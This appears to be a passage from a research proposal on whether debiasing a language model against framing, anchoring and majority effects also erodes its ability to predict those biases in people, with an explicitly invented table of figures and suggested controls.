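Suppose that 30 percent of people choose a certain option without the cue and 50 percent choose it with the cue, a shift of 20 percentage points. The following numbers are invented:

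| Shift caused by the cue, in points | Before debiasing | After, if the abilities separate | After, if they are tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model's own answer | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Model's prediction for people | 14 | 13 | 4 |

The first column doesn't show whether the predicted shift of 14 points comes from information about people or from the model projecting its own shift of 15 onto them. Debiasing the model helps distinguish the two. If the prediction is still about 13 afterward, the model has information about people that doesn't depend on its own judgement. If it falls to 4, the model now predicts that people are nearly as hard to sway as it is, and its error has grown from 6 points to 16.

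A rough measure of leakage is the fall in the predicted shift divided by the fall in the model's own shift. It is 1/13, or 8 percent, in the first case and 10/13, or 77 percent, in the second. Real results would probably lie between these. Testing the model at several stages of debiasing would show whether the predicted shift falls along with the model's own.

A sample of 500 people per version would be enough to show that a prediction of 4 is wrong, because the 95 percent interval around the human shift would be about 6 points either way. It would not be enough to tell whether 13 or 14 is closer to the truth. Training runs vary by chance, so the researchers should repeat the debiasing with several random seeds.

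A fall to 4 could also have causes other than a link between the two abilities. Any further training might make the model's predictions vaguer, pulling them all toward an even split. To test for this, researchers could train a second copy of the model for just as long on the same questions without cues. If its predicted shift also fell to 4, the debiasing would not be the cause.

Some of the problems should include helpful cues, such as a suggestion from a source that has usually been right, to check that the model still uses them in its own answers.

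Testing biases left out of the training would help to explain any loss in the model's ability to predict people. Suppose researchers train the model against anchoring and following the majority, and its own framing effect stays the same. If it then predicts a smaller framing effect in people than before, a change in its own response to framing can't be the cause. Training has more likely led it to treat people as rational in general, which examples about people might correct.

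Role-play could give a different result from prediction. If the predicted shift stays at 13 but the characters the model plays shift by only 4, the model can still predict how people react but no longer reproduces those reactions in character. It could still be used to warn a patient about the wording of a leaflet, but it would be a poor stand-in for patients in a study.

The same experiment could compare the designs. If the predicted shift falls to 4 after ordinary debiasing, the researchers could train another copy with predictions about people mixed into the data. If that copy's own answers shift by 2 and it still predicts a shift of about 14 for people, including on kinds of problems absent from the mixture, one set of weights is enough. If not, a separate predictor or a switchable adapter would be worth the extra resources.
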